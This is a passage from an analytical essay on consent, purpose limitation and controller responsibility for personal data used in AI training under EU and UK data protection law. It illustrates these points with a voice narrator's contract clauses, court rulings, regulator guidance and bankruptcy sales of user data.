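Someone can favour other legal grounds without agreeing with Pistilli and Trevelin that consent and AI are conceptually mismatched. The argument that datasets contain billions of items is about the work of getting consent, and wouldn't apply to a dataset of a hundred narrators. Solove argues that people rarely understand or freely choose what they agree to, which makes their consent poor but doesn't mean there is nothing to consent to. The industry letter criticises even the Commission's proposal for giving way wherever other EU or national laws require consent, an exception that would be odd if nobody could consent to AI training.

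If consent were incoherent because nobody can say what a general-purpose model is for, legitimate interests would have much the same problem. The European Data Protection Board asks developers to state their interest clearly and includes the model's possible later uses in the balancing test, so a developer that can't describe those uses to the narrator would also be unable to describe them to a regulator.

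Consent and legitimate interests differ mainly in who bears the uncertainty. When a developer asks for consent, the person asked can refuse because the answer is vague. When it relies on legitimate interests, the developer weighs its own interests against those of the people affected before training begins, and a regulator or court may review its decision years later, if at all. A company judging its own case will tend to find in its own favour. Independent review before training would reduce this problem, but it would also slow down a process that supporters want to keep fast.

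The two grounds also differ morally. Consent permits something that would otherwise wrong the person. A company that relies on its legitimate interest claims to wrong nobody, because what it does is important enough and harms people little enough. This is plausible when a model learns ordinary English from public comments. A person who read the same comments to improve her English would wrong nobody, though she would remember far less of them and couldn't sell the result to millions of customers. It isn't plausible when a company sells a recognisable copy of someone's voice, because the company's profits, or even its users' enjoyment, don't seem the right kind of reason to let strangers speak as that person.

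Legitimate interests is a suitable legal basis for training in which no one person's data matters much, and consent suits copying particular people. A developer may use the same recordings for both, so the law would have to tie the consent requirement to how the recordings are used, not only to the dataset.

The two grounds can also interfere with each other. Under the Board's 2020 guidelines on consent, a company that has asked for consent can't switch to legitimate interests when the consent turns out to be invalid or the person withdraws it. So the voice company can't ask the narrator and then ignore her answer. But the developer is a separate controller and never asked her anything. If she had allowed her recordings to be used for audiobooks only, the developer could still claim a legitimate interest in training a general speech model on them. Her refusal would count in the balancing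 test as evidence of what she expected, but it wouldn't by itself rule out the training.

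## Whether a purpose can be stated specifically enough

The GDPR's "purpose limitation" rule requires organisations to collect personal data for specified purposes and bars later uses that are incompatible with them. Critics doubt that AI developers can specify a purpose at all. Giannopoulou (2020), in *Algorithmic systems*, asks how anyone can consent to data processing when its purpose is "impossible to predict, specify, and explain ex ante" (beforehand).

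Some people who want more data for AI agree that purposes are hard to state specifically, and would give up the principle of purpose limitation. Biega and Finck (2021), in *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems*, quote Lokke Moerel and Corien Prins, who wrote in 2016 that purpose limitation "will have to be abandoned" because of developments such as big data. Biega and Finck disagree. They cite studies of search, translation and recommendation systems in which each extra batch of data improved the results by less than the one before, and they blame the principle's poor record partly on weak enforcement and a lack of concrete guidance. But the systems they examine have a known purpose, such as recommending products. A general-purpose model is a harder case because its developer hasn't settled on a specific purpose.

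### How much detail the law requires

The Article 29 Working Party's *Opinion 03/2013 on purpose limitation* gives the most useful account of the legal test. The Working Party, a group of European regulators later replaced by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), was interpreting a 1995 directive whose rule on purposes the GDPR kept. In its view, a purpose must be detailed enough to show which kinds of processing it does and doesn't include. "Improving users' experience", "marketing purposes", "IT-security purposes" and "future research" usually fail this test without more detail. "Training AI models" seems at least as vague as any of them.

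Longer descriptions aren't necessarily better, since a legalistic one can hide the purpose among disclaimers. A company may group related operations under one overall purpose, but it shouldn't use a broad label to justify operations that are only remotely related. The company's staff, its contractors, the regulators and the people whose data it holds should all understand the purpose the same way. The Working Party also thought that a company gains nothing from describing its purpose badly, because regulators would then reconstruct the purpose from the facts and from what people could reasonably have expected.

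Researchers can state their purposes more broadly. Recital 33 of the GDPR lets people consent to "certain areas of scientific research", because researchers often can't fully identify their purposes when they collect data. The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026), released for consultation in April, give oncology and criminology as examples. Under the guidelines, "scientific research" alone is too vague. Researchers who rely on broad consent should make up for the missing detail, for instance by publishing what each project does with the data, setting an expiry date or having an independent body review new projects. If a project falls outside the area people agreed to, researchers should ask them for new consent.

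An AI company can use this allowance only if its work is genuinely scientific. The EDPB lists six indicators of scientific research, including a systematic method, ethical standards, independent and qualified researchers, and results that others can check. One of its invented examples is a start-up that studies bias in generative AI with a university, under ethical review, and publishes the findings. This counts as research even though the start-up may also profit from the results. A retailer that analyses its customers' purchases to plan its marketing isn't doing research. A developer that trains a speech model to license it, publishes nothing and has no ethical review looks much more like the retailer.

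### What regulators expect of general-purpose models

The French data protection authority, CNIL, has gone furthest in saying how a developer should state a purpose when it doesn't know how others will use its model. The developer must name the type of system and list the capabilities it can reasonably foresee. CNIL accepts "development of a large language model" if the developer adds that the model can answer questions, write emails or computer code, translate, summarise and so on. It also accepts a voice recognition model that can identify a speaker and the speaker's language, age and gender. It rejects "development of a generative AI model" because this doesn't list capabilities, and a model "to identify a person's age" because the type of system is missing. CNIL's *AI checklist* (2026) repeats the rule.

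If the developer already knows how the system will be used, the purpose of the training follows from that use. CNIL's example is an organisation that collects photographs taken on trains to teach a system to measure passenger numbers. Even then, the organisation has to assess training and use separately.

Under CNIL's rule, a purpose can be specific enough for a regulator even if nobody has chosen a product. It may not be specific enough for a person deciding whether to agree. The approved description of a language model ends in "etc." and covers most of what anyone does with text. A reader learns from it that the model can write letters, but not whether a bank will use it to write letters refusing loans. As good practice, CNIL recommends that developers also mention the riskiest capabilities, any functions they have excluded by design and the conditions of use. These details would help a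 person most, but CNIL doesn't require them. The rule applies whatever the legal ground for the training, so satisfying it doesn't show that anyone's consent was specific.

Britain's regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), takes a similar position but gives less detail. Its *Generative AI second call for evidence*, published in February 2024, warned that developers who rely on a purpose as broad as "developing a generative AI model" will have trouble explaining what that purpose covers. The ICO regards collecting data from the web, developing a model and building an application on the model as separate purposes, even when one company does all three. It concedes that the early purposes are harder to define, but still expects developers to consider what kinds of application the model could lead to and what the model will be able to do.

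The ICO's *Response to the consultation series on generative AI* (2024) summarises replies from 46 organisations and one member of the public. Of the 16 who used the survey form, 12 agreed with the ICO's overall analysis. Developers argued that the open-ended uses of their models make it hard to be explicit about purposes during training, and some civil society groups called it impossible. The two sides largely agree on the facts, but developers see them as a reason to relax the rule, while the civil society groups' view implies that the training breaks it. Respondents of all kinds asked for examples of an acceptable purpose. The ICO kept its position and promised only to consider examples for its next guidance. According to Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026), the ICO now also has a legal duty to write an AI code of practice, which would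 be a sensible place for the examples.

Bhatti (2024), in *Comments to the ICO on Generative AI*, argues that regulators should apply purpose limitation only to organisations that fine-tune a model (train it further for a particular use), because the uses of a general-purpose model are unknown by definition. Purposes are easier to state at this stage, as most of the ICO's respondents agreed. But the rule would protect only the people whose data the adapting firm adds, not the far larger number in the original dataset. CNIL admits in its *Summary of contributions* (2024) that fine-tuning blurs its division between development and use, but it favours keeping controls on the earlier stage because building the original model takes the most data.

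Some financial firms told the ICO that they would lose the power to choose how they use a model if developers had to fix the purposes during training. They would probably lose at least some of that power, but a stated purpose can protect the people in the dataset only if it stops customers from doing some things.

### When a company wants to use the data for something else

Companies are sometimes allowed to use data for a purpose they didn't mention. The Working Party pointed out that European law bans incompatible uses, which leaves room for uses that are different but compatible. To judge compatibility, it suggested looking at how closely the purposes are related, what people would expect given the context, how sensitive the data is and how the new use would affect people, and what safeguards the company has adopted. The GDPR now contains a similar list.

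Suppose a voice company has recorded narrators for audiobooks. By these standards, using the recordings for a museum's audio guide would be a small change of purpose, but using them to build a system that recognises people by their voices would be a large one, because the narrators wouldn't expect it and it could expose them to surveillance.

If the company originally relied on consent, showing that the new use is compatible isn't enough. The EDPB notes that a change of purpose may conflict with the requirement that consent be specific. If the new use goes beyond what the person agreed to, the company must get fresh consent or find another legal ground. So even for the museum guide, the voice company can't rely on compatibility and a consent that covered only audiobooks.

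EU law presumes that scientific research is compatible with whatever purpose the data was collected for. In one of the EDPB's examples, a private institute gathers public social media posts to study how people write a dialect. It then uses the posts to develop an app that helps speakers with their spelling, so that it can research how their writing improves. The institute doesn't need to test whether the two purposes are compatible, but it must weigh its interests against those of the people who wrote the posts. In a factsheet on the guidelines, the EDPB (2026) stresses that researchers who benefit from the presumption still need a valid legal ground and safeguards.

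The presumption also applies when one organisation passes data to another for research. A voice company could therefore give its recordings to a university laboratory without a compatibility test, but the laboratory would need to carry out the test before using them for anything other than research, such as a commercial reading app.

British law has become stricter than EU law about reusing data that people gave by consent. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* rewrote the rule on purposes, and most of its data protection reforms took effect on 5 February 2026. The ICO's *Principle (b): Purpose limitation*, updated in March 2026, explains that a company that originally relied on consent can't use the general test of whether a new purpose is compatible with the original one. It needs fresh consent, apart from exceptions such as proving that it complies with data protection law. For certain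 other purposes, such as investigating crime or responding to an emergency, it may reuse the data without asking again if it can't reasonably be expected to ask. Research isn't among the exceptions, as the wording reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 8A* confirms. A company that relied on a different legal ground can reuse its data for research, or for anything that passes the compatibility test, though the ICO's *What does data protection law say about the compatible reuse* says it must normally update its privacy information first.

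Oddly, this gives a company that asked people for permission less freedom than one that never did. The difference is defensible, since someone who agreed to audiobooks was given a limit and may have agreed because of it. But it gives companies a reason not to ask. The British rule may also be weaker for organisations further along the chain. It refers to the purposes for which "the controller" collected the data, "whether from the data subject or otherwise". A developer that obtains recordings from a dataset firm is a new controller with its own purposes, and on this wording the strict rule seems to apply only if the developer itself relied on consent.

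### Three clauses for the narrator

Suppose the voice company lets the narrator choose between three clauses.

- **Audiobook clause:** the company may use her recordings only to produce audiobooks for one app, which the contract names.
- **Speech clause:** it may use them in products that speak, except for political messages, advertising, sexual material and anything presented as her own opinion. An independent panel has to approve each new kind of product.
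- **Training clause:** it may use them for "training AI models".

With the audiobook clause, the narrator can easily tell what is at stake. She can try the app, ask how many books it will publish and estimate how much work she might lose to it, although she can't tell which books it will read, and some may be very bad.

The speech clause leaves more uses open. She knows that her voice won't sell anything or support a candidate, but the panel could approve its use on a debt collector's telephone line. As with any broad consent, she would need to know who sits on the panel and what it has approved so far.

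She learns very little from the training clause. She can't even tell whether the model will produce speech or identify speakers by their voices, since both kinds of system are AI models. CNIL's rule would help, because a company that had to write "a speech model that can imitate individual speakers" would at least have told her that strangers might hear a copy of her voice.

An outsider, such as a judge, could settle most disputes about the audiobook and speech clauses by reading them.

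| Disputed use | Audiobook clause | Speech clause |
|---|---|---|
| A thriller in the named app | Allowed | Allowed once the panel has approved audiobooks |
| A politician's memoir in the named app | Allowed | Doubtful, because it may be a political message |
| A museum's audio guide | Not allowed | Allowed if the panel approves |
| A political advertisement | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| A system that identifies speakers | Not allowed | Not allowed |

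The audiobook clause plainly allows a politician's memoir, even if the narrator detests the politician, so a specific permission can still allow uses the narrator doesn't want. The speech clause requires someone to decide whether a memoir is a political message, but that question is narrow, and the panel could answer it before the book comes out.

In all five cases, the training clause permits training but doesn't specify what anyone may do with the trained model. The voice company would argue that people train models in order to use them. The narrator could answer that the ICO treats building an application as a separate purpose from developing a model. Under the Working Party's approach, a regulator would look at the circumstances. If the company had talked to her only about audiobooks and then given her novels to read, it would struggle to defend the political advertisement. The vague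 clause might therefore permit less than the company's lawyers hoped, but the narrator would have to start a dispute to establish that, and she may never hear the advertisement.

It is harder to say whether all five organisations could comply. At present, the developer mixes the narrator's recordings with many other voices and licenses the resulting model to several firms. That would break the audiobook clause as soon as any other product used the model to generate speech, even if nobody could hear her voice in the output. The companies could reorganise the work so that the dataset firm leaves her recordings out, the developer trains its general model on other people's speech, and the adapting firm adds her voice at the end, in a version that only the named app uses. The app company would also have to change its product, which currently reads out whatever text a user supplies.

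The speech clause fits the existing chain better, because the developer could use her recordings in a general speech model if its customers accepted the exclusions. Whether such terms would bind every later firm is a separate problem. But if each of a thousand narrators had her own list, the developer would have to follow them all. A standard list, perhaps negotiated by a union, would solve this. The clause would also have to specify whether users may listen in private to a campaign leaflet they have pasted into the app, since the app company can hardly check every text beforehand.

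The training clause forbids the dataset firm and the developer almost nothing, so they could comply without changing anything. The adapting firm and the app company couldn't tell whether they had permission.

### Written limits and a model's abilities

These clauses, like the earlier contract for reading books aloud, don't require a forecast of every sentence the voice will say. The Working Party's test doesn't require one either, so Giannopoulou's difficulty doesn't arise for the audiobook clause, whose purpose the company can state in one line.

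Forecasts still matter for accidents. A model might produce something close to the narrator's voice when a user has asked for a different one, and no list of permitted uses would prevent that. New abilities can also expose gaps in a clause. If a later version of the model can read in Finnish, which the narrator doesn't speak, it is unclear whether the audiobook clause covers Finnish books. A clause that lists what a company may do works better in such cases than one that lists what it may not do, because it forbids anything nobody thought of unless she agrees to it. The speech clause needs its panel for this reason.

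Critics reply that a model able to read novels in her voice can read anything else in it, and a well-written clause doesn't answer this objection. CNIL gives examples of systems that developers can limit by design: a language model that handles only short texts, a vision system too slow to work in real time, and a classifier with a fixed list of categories. These limits are technical, whereas a limit such as "nothing political" depends on what the words mean and who is using them.

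However, a company can limit what a product does even if it can't limit what the model inside it is able to do. The audiobook app could offer only finished recordings from a catalogue, with no box for typing text, and the company could keep the model on its own servers. Strangers then couldn't make the voice endorse anybody. The speech clause offers less protection, because more firms would have access to the model and the narrator would have to rely on their contracts and on someone checking them.

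The critics' reply is therefore mostly about the risk that somebody will break the limit, not about whether the limit is specific. A homeowner who gives a cleaner a key for Tuesday mornings has given a specific permission, even though the key also works on Sundays. She would be foolish to give a thousand copies to strangers on the same terms, but the terms would be just as clear. Without a specific limit, nobody could say that a person who came in on Sunday had done anything wrong.

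The risk is still a good reason for the narrator to refuse, and the voice company ought to explain it to her. The risk is greatest when a developer wants to sell a model for any use. That developer can list the model's abilities, which may satisfy CNIL, but it can't honestly offer her the audiobook clause or the speech clause.

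## Who receives the consent when several organisations are involved

A permission can state its purpose exactly and still leave open who may use it. Suppose the narrator agrees that any charity making audiobooks for blind children may use a synthetic copy of her voice for those books. She doesn't know which charities will use it, and some may not exist yet. But the basic form of consent, "A permits B to do X", seems to require a particular B.

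People can consent to recipients they describe but do not name. A farmer who leaves a crate of apples at her gate with a sign saying "Help yourself" permits every passer-by to take one, even people she will never meet, so taking one is not theft. Photographers do much the same when they publish pictures under a licence that lets anyone reuse them. Consent to an unnamed recipient is therefore coherent, and the objection to it has to be about what people lose.

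People who don't know which organisation will receive their consent can't judge whether to trust it. A farmer might not mind who eats her apples, but a narrator might trust one publisher to keep to the terms and not another, even if both had signed the same contract.

Worse, they may also have no one to hold responsible for keeping to the limits. If the narrator's voice turns up in a political advertisement, she has to find out who made it and get them to stop, whereas a farmer whose whole crate is taken by a driver is short of some apples and takes down the sign. Pistilli and Trevelin add that the organisations in a chain may work under different countries' laws, which can leave it unclear what rights the narrator has and which regulator could help her.

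She could do without the first protection and keep the second if one company she knew agreed to take responsibility for all the others. EU judges have come close to requiring this in disputes about telephone directories.

### One consent for many directories

Under Recital 42 of the GDPR, a person giving consent should know at least who the controller is, which seems to rule out consent to recipients nobody has chosen yet. But the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has let one consent cover several companies, including some unknown to the person who gave it.

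Deutsche Telekom ran a telephone network and a nationwide directory enquiry service. The German regulator ordered it to give competitors all the subscriber data it used for that service, including data about other operators' customers. According to a case summary by the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), at least some of those people had agreed only to publication by Deutsche Telekom, and the company challenged the order. In May 2011 the CJEU decided that EU law allowed Germany to require the transfer without fresh consent if subscribers knew, before their details first appeared in a directory, what the directory was for and that another company might receive the details. There also had to be a guarantee that nobody would use the details for anything else.

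The court reasoned that the subscribers had consented to a purpose, publication in a directory, and not to a particular publisher. This is surprising, because they had agreed only to publication by Deutsche Telekom. The woman in Manson's example who lets B into her home hasn't given C permission to enter, even if C would only sit in the same chair. The court's result is easier to accept because directories are public. Anyone could already look up the number, so a second publisher added little exposure.

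The CJEU's *Proximus NV v Gegevensbeschermingsautoriteit* (2022) deals with a man who wanted to withdraw from telephone directories. In January 2019 the man, a customer of the Belgian operator Telenet, asked Proximus, which publishes directories, to remove his details from its own directories and those of other companies. Proximus changed a code in his record, but eighteen days later Telenet sent a routine update that didn't mark the details as confidential, and Proximus's computers automatically put them back. In August he discovered that his number was in the directories. Proximus told him it had no insight into other publishers' internal procedures. The Belgian data protection authority fined Proximus €20,000.

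The CJEU held that publishers need a subscriber's consent, as the GDPR defines it, and rejected Proximus's argument that it had never needed consent because subscribers had only a right to opt out. When the subscriber consents, he doesn't have to know the identity of every publisher that will use his details. Since all the companies rely on the same consent, he can withdraw it by contacting any one of them. That company must inform the company that supplied the details and any companies it passed them to, and they must inform others in turn. Otherwise he might have to write to every operator, and withdrawing would be harder than agreeing. The authority could also order Proximus to take reasonable steps to tell search engines.

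This makes up for most of what is lost when a recipient isn't named. The subscriber always knows one company, and that company can't make him find the others himself. In this case, however, a single automatic update between two companies undid his request. Better record-keeping would fix this ordinary fault, so it counts as a condition for consent that wasn't met in practice.

### How far the directory cases reach AI

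The publishers in these cases all did the same thing with the same data, whereas the companies in the narrator's chain do different things. If her contract clearly allowed the training of a speech model for audiobooks, then under the reasoning in the directory cases a second developer might be able to train a similar model on the same recordings, but a customer of the developer couldn't use the model for telephone sales. In *Proximus*, the CJEU repeated that an additional purpose needs renewed consent, which either the company that first collected the data or the one that now holds it may obtain. That choice would suit the narrator's developer, which has only a speaker number for her and would have to reach her through the voice company.

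Under the audiobook clause, all five companies would share the overall purpose of getting books read aloud, and one consent could reasonably cover the whole chain. They no longer share that purpose once the developer licenses the same model to anyone who pays.

There are other reasons for caution. Both judgments interpret a special directive on electronic communications, so a court wouldn't have to extend them to AI. In a 2017 case involving the operator Tele2, the CJEU applied the rule to publishers in other member states. As Scottish Legal News reports in *Phone subscriber's consent to data publication covers all member states*, the court noted that directory companies across the EU work within a highly harmonised set of rules, whereas developers who train speech models may be anywhere in the world. The Belgian subscriber could also discover the breach by looking for his own number, but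 the narrator has no list of products in which to look for her voice.

The EDPB's 2020 guidelines on consent are stricter than the directory cases, since under them a company should name every other controller that will rely on the consent it collects. This looks like the better rule for recordings, and it needn't be burdensome. The dataset firm knows which developers have bought a licence. If it told the voice company about each new one before handing over the recordings, the voice company could ask the narrator. There are proposals for attaching such information to the data itself, but two companies with a short list of customers hardly need new technology for this.

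### Which company has to ask

Naming the companies doesn't settle which of them must ask for consent, or for what. The CJEU answered this for websites in *Fashion ID* (2019). Fashion ID, an online clothing shop, had put Facebook's "Like" button on its site. The button sent data to Facebook about everyone who opened the page, whether or not they clicked it, had a Facebook account or knew about the transfer. The consumer association of North Rhine-Westphalia sued the shop.

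Although the shop never saw the data, the judges found that it was a joint controller with Facebook, meaning that the two companies together decided why and how to process the data. The shop had chosen to install the button, and it gained publicity on Facebook in return. But it was a joint controller only for collecting the data and sending them to Facebook, because it had no say in what Facebook did next.

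The duty to obtain consent follows the same division. The shop must obtain it, because a visit to its page triggers the transfer and a later request from Facebook would come too late. The shop's request and the information it must give need only cover collection and transfer. If the two companies rely on legitimate interests instead, each must have an interest of its own.

Pistilli and Trevelin asked whether every organisation in a chain should obtain consent for its own stage, and *Fashion ID* suggests a partial answer. Each controller needs a legal ground for the operations it controls. Where that ground is consent, the company in contact with the person is best placed to ask for it before those operations begin. The voice company must therefore ask the narrator for consent to record her and pass the recordings on. If it has no part in deciding how the developer trains the model, it needn't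 ask about the training. But if it recorded her to the developer's specification in return for a share of the model's earnings, it might well be a joint controller for the training too.

The division is fair to the shop, which can't control Facebook, but it can leave visitors badly informed. A visitor could receive a lawful notice from the shop and still not know what Facebook will do with the data, which is what she most wants to know. Facebook has to explain that separately, and she has to put the two explanations together. With five companies, she would have to collect five explanations, and she'd probably stop at the first. It would be better for the voice company to explain the whole chain as far as anyone knows it, and nothing in the judgment prevents this.

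### Contracts that try to move the responsibility

Companies often try to settle their roles by contract, but Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, judges those roles by what each company actually decides. The ICO's *Allocating controllership across the generative AI supply chain* applies this test to "closed-access" models, which customers can use only on the developer's terms. The developer has already chosen the training data, model design, safeguards and means of distribution, and these choices largely determine how customers will process personal data. The ICO therefore thinks the developer is unlikely to be a mere processor once the model is in use, and more likely to be a joint controller with its customer.

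The consultation drew only 16 responses, five of them from technology companies. Developers accepted that they are controllers while they build a model, but most didn't want that responsibility afterwards. They argued that customers choose the purposes, particularly customers who fine-tune a model themselves. An industry body pointed out that a dominant company could use a joint arrangement to push its duties onto a weaker partner, and that people might wait longer for copies of their data. One technology company thought clear contracts would work better.

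The worry about dominant companies is reasonable, since the narrator's app company lacks the power to bargain with a large developer. But it is an even stronger objection to relying on contracts, because the more powerful party usually writes them. The ICO kept its position and explained that joint controllers don't share every duty equally. They have to agree which of them does what, and the facts override an agreement that misdescribes their roles.

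Whether the companies are joint or separate controllers matters to the narrator mainly when something goes wrong. If the developer and the app company are joint controllers, Article 26 of the GDPR lets her exercise her rights against either one, whatever they have agreed between themselves. If each controls only its own stage, the app company can truthfully tell her that the training was not its decision.

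The ICO's answer works best for a customer who uses a model through the developer's servers. A developer that publishes its model for anyone to download has much less influence over how others use it. Software agents carry out tasks with little supervision and may call on other companies' systems, which makes it even harder to determine each organisation's role. The ICO's report on agents lists this as one of the new risks.

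### Using a model that someone else trained unlawfully

A company can also face a legal problem that another organisation caused. Suppose the narrator permitted the use of her recordings only for audiobooks, but the developer trained a general speech model on them without any other legal ground. The app company then buys access to the model in good faith. In Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB distinguishes three situations.

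| Who uses the model, and what it contains | Effect of the unlawful training |
|---|---|
| The developer uses it, and it still contains personal data | Regulators decide case by case; if they order the developer to delete the data, it can't go on using them in the model |
| Another company uses it, and it still contains personal data | Regulators assess both companies, and ask whether the second one checked how the developer made the model |
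| Anyone uses it, and it no longer contains personal data | The use isn't affected, though regulators can still act against the developer for the training |

The app company would be in the middle row, since a model that can reproduce the narrator's voice very probably still contains personal data about her. The EDPB expects such a company to make an appropriate assessment before it uses the model, looking at where the training data came from, whether they came from a data breach, and whether a regulator or court has found that the developer broke the law. How thorough the assessment must be depends on the risks to the people in the training data. For high-risk systems, the AI Act requires the developer to declare that its system complies with data protection law. The EDPB lets regulators take this declaration into account but doesn't treat it as conclusive.

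If the app company relies on legitimate interests, the unlawful training also counts in the balancing test. It carries more weight if the breach was serious or if the model has no filters to stop it from revealing personal data. Regulators can fine the developer or order it to delete part of the dataset. If partial deletion isn't possible, they can order it to delete the whole dataset or the model, provided this is proportionate. An app built on a deleted model would stop working, so its owner has its own interest in checking that the training was lawful.

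The app company knows only the adapting firm, but it could ask who trained the model, request a description of the recordings and the licences, and search for rulings against the developer. It couldn't be expected to read a thousand narrators' contracts, and the opinion doesn't require that. The clearest warning signs the EDPB mentions are public, such as a court's finding of an infringement, but they may appear years after the training. Until then, a company that asks few questions will often find no sign of a problem. Regulators could correct this by treating a supplier's refusal to say where its data came from as a warning sign.

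Even a careful check wouldn't supply the missing consent. Like Hurd's vaccinating doctor, the app company would have only an excuse. It may deserve no punishment for what it has already done, but once it learns the truth, it has no excuse for continuing to sell her voice.

The rule for anonymous models is more troubling, because a developer could ignore people's refusals, train its model, remove whatever identifies them and leave its customers free to use the result. The EDPB's position is logical, since the GDPR covers only personal data, and the EDPB warns regulators not to accept a bare claim that a model is anonymous. But anonymity doesn't help someone who refused because she didn't want to help build a competitor, and her only remaining protection is the penalty the developer may face.

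### When the recipient is sold

People can also consent to share their data with an organisation they trust, and find years later that somebody else has bought that organisation. 23andMe, the American genetic testing company, filed for bankruptcy in March 2025 with the DNA data of about 15 million customers. The drug maker Regeneron won the auction with a bid of $256 million, but a non-profit led by 23andMe's co-founder Anne Wojcicki then outbid it with $305 million. Twenty-seven states and the District of Columbia sued, arguing that the company couldn't sell such data without each customer's express consent. A judge approved the sale to the non-profit in June.

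23andMe had warned customers in its privacy statement that their data could be sold in a bankruptcy, and both bidders promised to follow its privacy policies. By the reasoning in the directory cases, customers would have had little ground for complaint, since the purpose and the terms stayed the same. Yet a customer could reasonably have accepted one buyer and not the other. A drug company and a non-profit have different reasons to look for exceptions in the same policy, and customers who guess wrong can't undo the disclosure of their DNA results. Customers could delete their accounts before the sale, which protected those who heard about it and acted in time.

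Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. It planned to auction the business, including users' chats. Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia objected. Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* quotes Maryland's attorney general, Anthony Brown, as saying that children had trusted the chatbots with their "innermost thoughts and deepest fears".

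Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026) summarises a press release by California's attorney general about Character.AI's proposed sale of user chats. The sale would cover chat histories from more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. The company had linked each chat to the user's profile and given risk scores to users it flagged. Some users had confided in characters that posed as therapists or doctors. The company had told users in its privacy policy that it didn't sell personal information. According to Constantin's *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* (2026), the only bidder the company had disclosed came into existence a day before the company picked it.

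Excluding minors' data from such a sale would remove the worst part of the plan, at least for minors who gave their real age, but it would not help adults. A buyer that ran the same service would use their chats for the same purpose as before, and the company could argue that selling a whole business differs from selling data, as lawyers recognise. A user who read that the company didn't sell personal information, and then told a "therapist" character about her marriage, would probably not have made that distinction. By Dougherty's test, the evidence available to the company supports her reading better, because the company wrote the promise and could have stated the exception explicitly.

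The company's creditors also have a claim, since the sale recovers some of their money and a chat service is worth less without its users' histories. But they can claim only what the company had, just as a lodger's creditors can't sell the room he rents. If users gave Character.AI permission to keep their chats but not to pass them on, the company had no right to sell them.

Asking for consent would also have been easy by the standards of AI. A company that runs accounts can show each adult a message at the next login that names the buyer and offers to transfer or delete their chats. People who never log in again would lose their histories, but most of them would hardly notice. Asking would have lowered the price the sellers received, but it would not have been difficult, so both cases are poor evidence that consent fails in principle when the recipient changes.

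### What a hospital can tell its patients

Hospitals are at the end of the chain, using models they didn't build on patients they deal with directly. Suppose a hospital buys a tool that looks for tumours in scans. The patient knows who is treating her, so unlike the narrator, she has a named and answerable recipient for her consent. But the hospital may not know much about the tool.

Michelle Mello, Danton Char and Sonnet Xu proposed a rule for such cases in the medical journal *JAMA* in September 2025. *Consent All the Way Down*, a commentary on Stanford Law School's website, describes and criticises the rule. Hospitals would judge each tool by its risk of physical harm and by how much patients could usefully do with the information. If both are high, the hospital should ask for consent. If only one is high, it should notify patients, and if neither is, it needn't tell them. Mello and her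 co-authors would have hospitals notify patients about emails drafted by AI, for instance, because a patient who knows may be quicker to question something odd.

The commentary argues that the rule relies on staff to catch the tool's errors, even though the rule's proponents concede that busy staff tend to trust the tool. It also argues that it is inconsistent to call patients too overloaded for more information and then rely on them to check AI-written notes. Finally, it questions whether hospitals can assess the risks. In a 2025 survey by the CHIME Foundation, only 8% of healthcare organisations were very confident that they could identify emerging AI risks, and little more than half had a formal process for approving AI tools. A hospital that can't assess a tool will be tempted to decide that patients don't need to be told about it.

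The last objection is the most damaging, because the whole rule depends on that assessment. The complaint about overloaded patients is weaker. A daughter who reads her mother's notes needs no medical training to see that they mention the wrong leg. The commentary concludes that consent is structurally impossible here, as in online privacy, and that expert intermediaries should judge the tools for patients. But it acknowledges that almost nobody has measured how many AI tools a typical hospital stay involves, or whether patients understand the forms. If a stay involves dozens of tools, patients can't weigh up each one, but they could still think carefully about the one or two that might seriously harm them, which is roughly what Mello and her co-authors propose.

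Telling patients that AI is involved can also have drawbacks. The commentary cites evidence that people found messages drafted by AI more empathetic than doctors' own, but rated them much lower once they knew the source. A patient might likewise refuse a tool that would have found her tumour. This risk is a poor reason to hide the tool's use, since patients are also free to refuse effective drugs, but it is a reason to explain how well the tool performs.

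Hospitals don't make the drugs they give patients, but they can describe them because manufacturers have to test them and disclose the results. With AI tools, Reed and colleagues explain, information often doesn't reach the user because suppliers treat it as a trade secret or don't know about the risk themselves, or because the risk arises only when several companies' products work together. A hospital can respond to secrecy by refusing to buy from a supplier that won't disclose its test results. It can look for the other two kinds of risk by trying the tool on its own past scans.

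The hospital could then tell the patient what the tool does, whether a doctor also reads the scan, how often the tool missed tumours in the hospital's own trial, and whether she can refuse it. It should also tell her what it doesn't know, such as how well the tool works for people with her rare condition. By Millum and Bromwich's standard, admitting ignorance doesn't invalidate her consent. She doesn't need to know whose scans the developer used for training to decide about her own treatment, but the hospital should have asked whether the developer obtained them lawfully.

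The supplier of an AI tool may want to keep a patient's scan to improve the product. The ICO's position is that a developer that uses data for its own purposes is a controller for that use. It rejected the argument, made by some respondents, that such a developer is only a processor because its customers also benefit from the improvement. A patient who lets the hospital run the tool on her scan has agreed to a step in her treatment. If the supplier also wants her consent to train its next model, the hospital should ask for it separately and treat her the same way if she says no.

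## Whether a person's terms follow the data

A patient who refuses to let a supplier train on her scan relies on the hospital to pass on her refusal or withhold the scan. The narrator relies on a chain of companies, but each buys from the one before it, so their contracts can at least include her terms. A developer that copies pictures or text from the web has no such contract, so it can learn of a refusal only from signals attached to the data or the website.

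### What can carry a refusal

The most common signal is robots.txt, a text file in which a website's operator lists which crawlers (automated programs) should stay away from which pages. It dates from 1994, long before anyone trained chatbots. Terms of service are the site's legal conditions, written for people to read. Image metadata is text stored invisibly in a picture file, often by the camera, and can include the copyright holder's name. The table includes the other main carriers.

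| Carrier | Who sets it | Who can read it | Where it usually gets lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| robots.txt | The site's operator | Any crawler that looks for it | When someone downloads from a list of addresses without checking the site's file |
| Terms of service | The site's operator | People, and software with some difficulty | At collection, because crawlers don't read them |
| Image metadata | The photographer, camera or editing program | Software that opens the file | When a platform strips it on upload |
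| Copyright notice | The owner or publisher | People, and software that searches for it | When a dataset separates the picture from its page |
| Watermark | The owner or a picture agency | People; software often misses it | When someone crops the picture or a filter fails |
| Dataset licence | Whoever compiles the dataset | Whoever obtains the dataset | When a developer mixes several datasets |
| Model licence | The developer | Whoever obtains the model | When a firm passes on the model without the terms |
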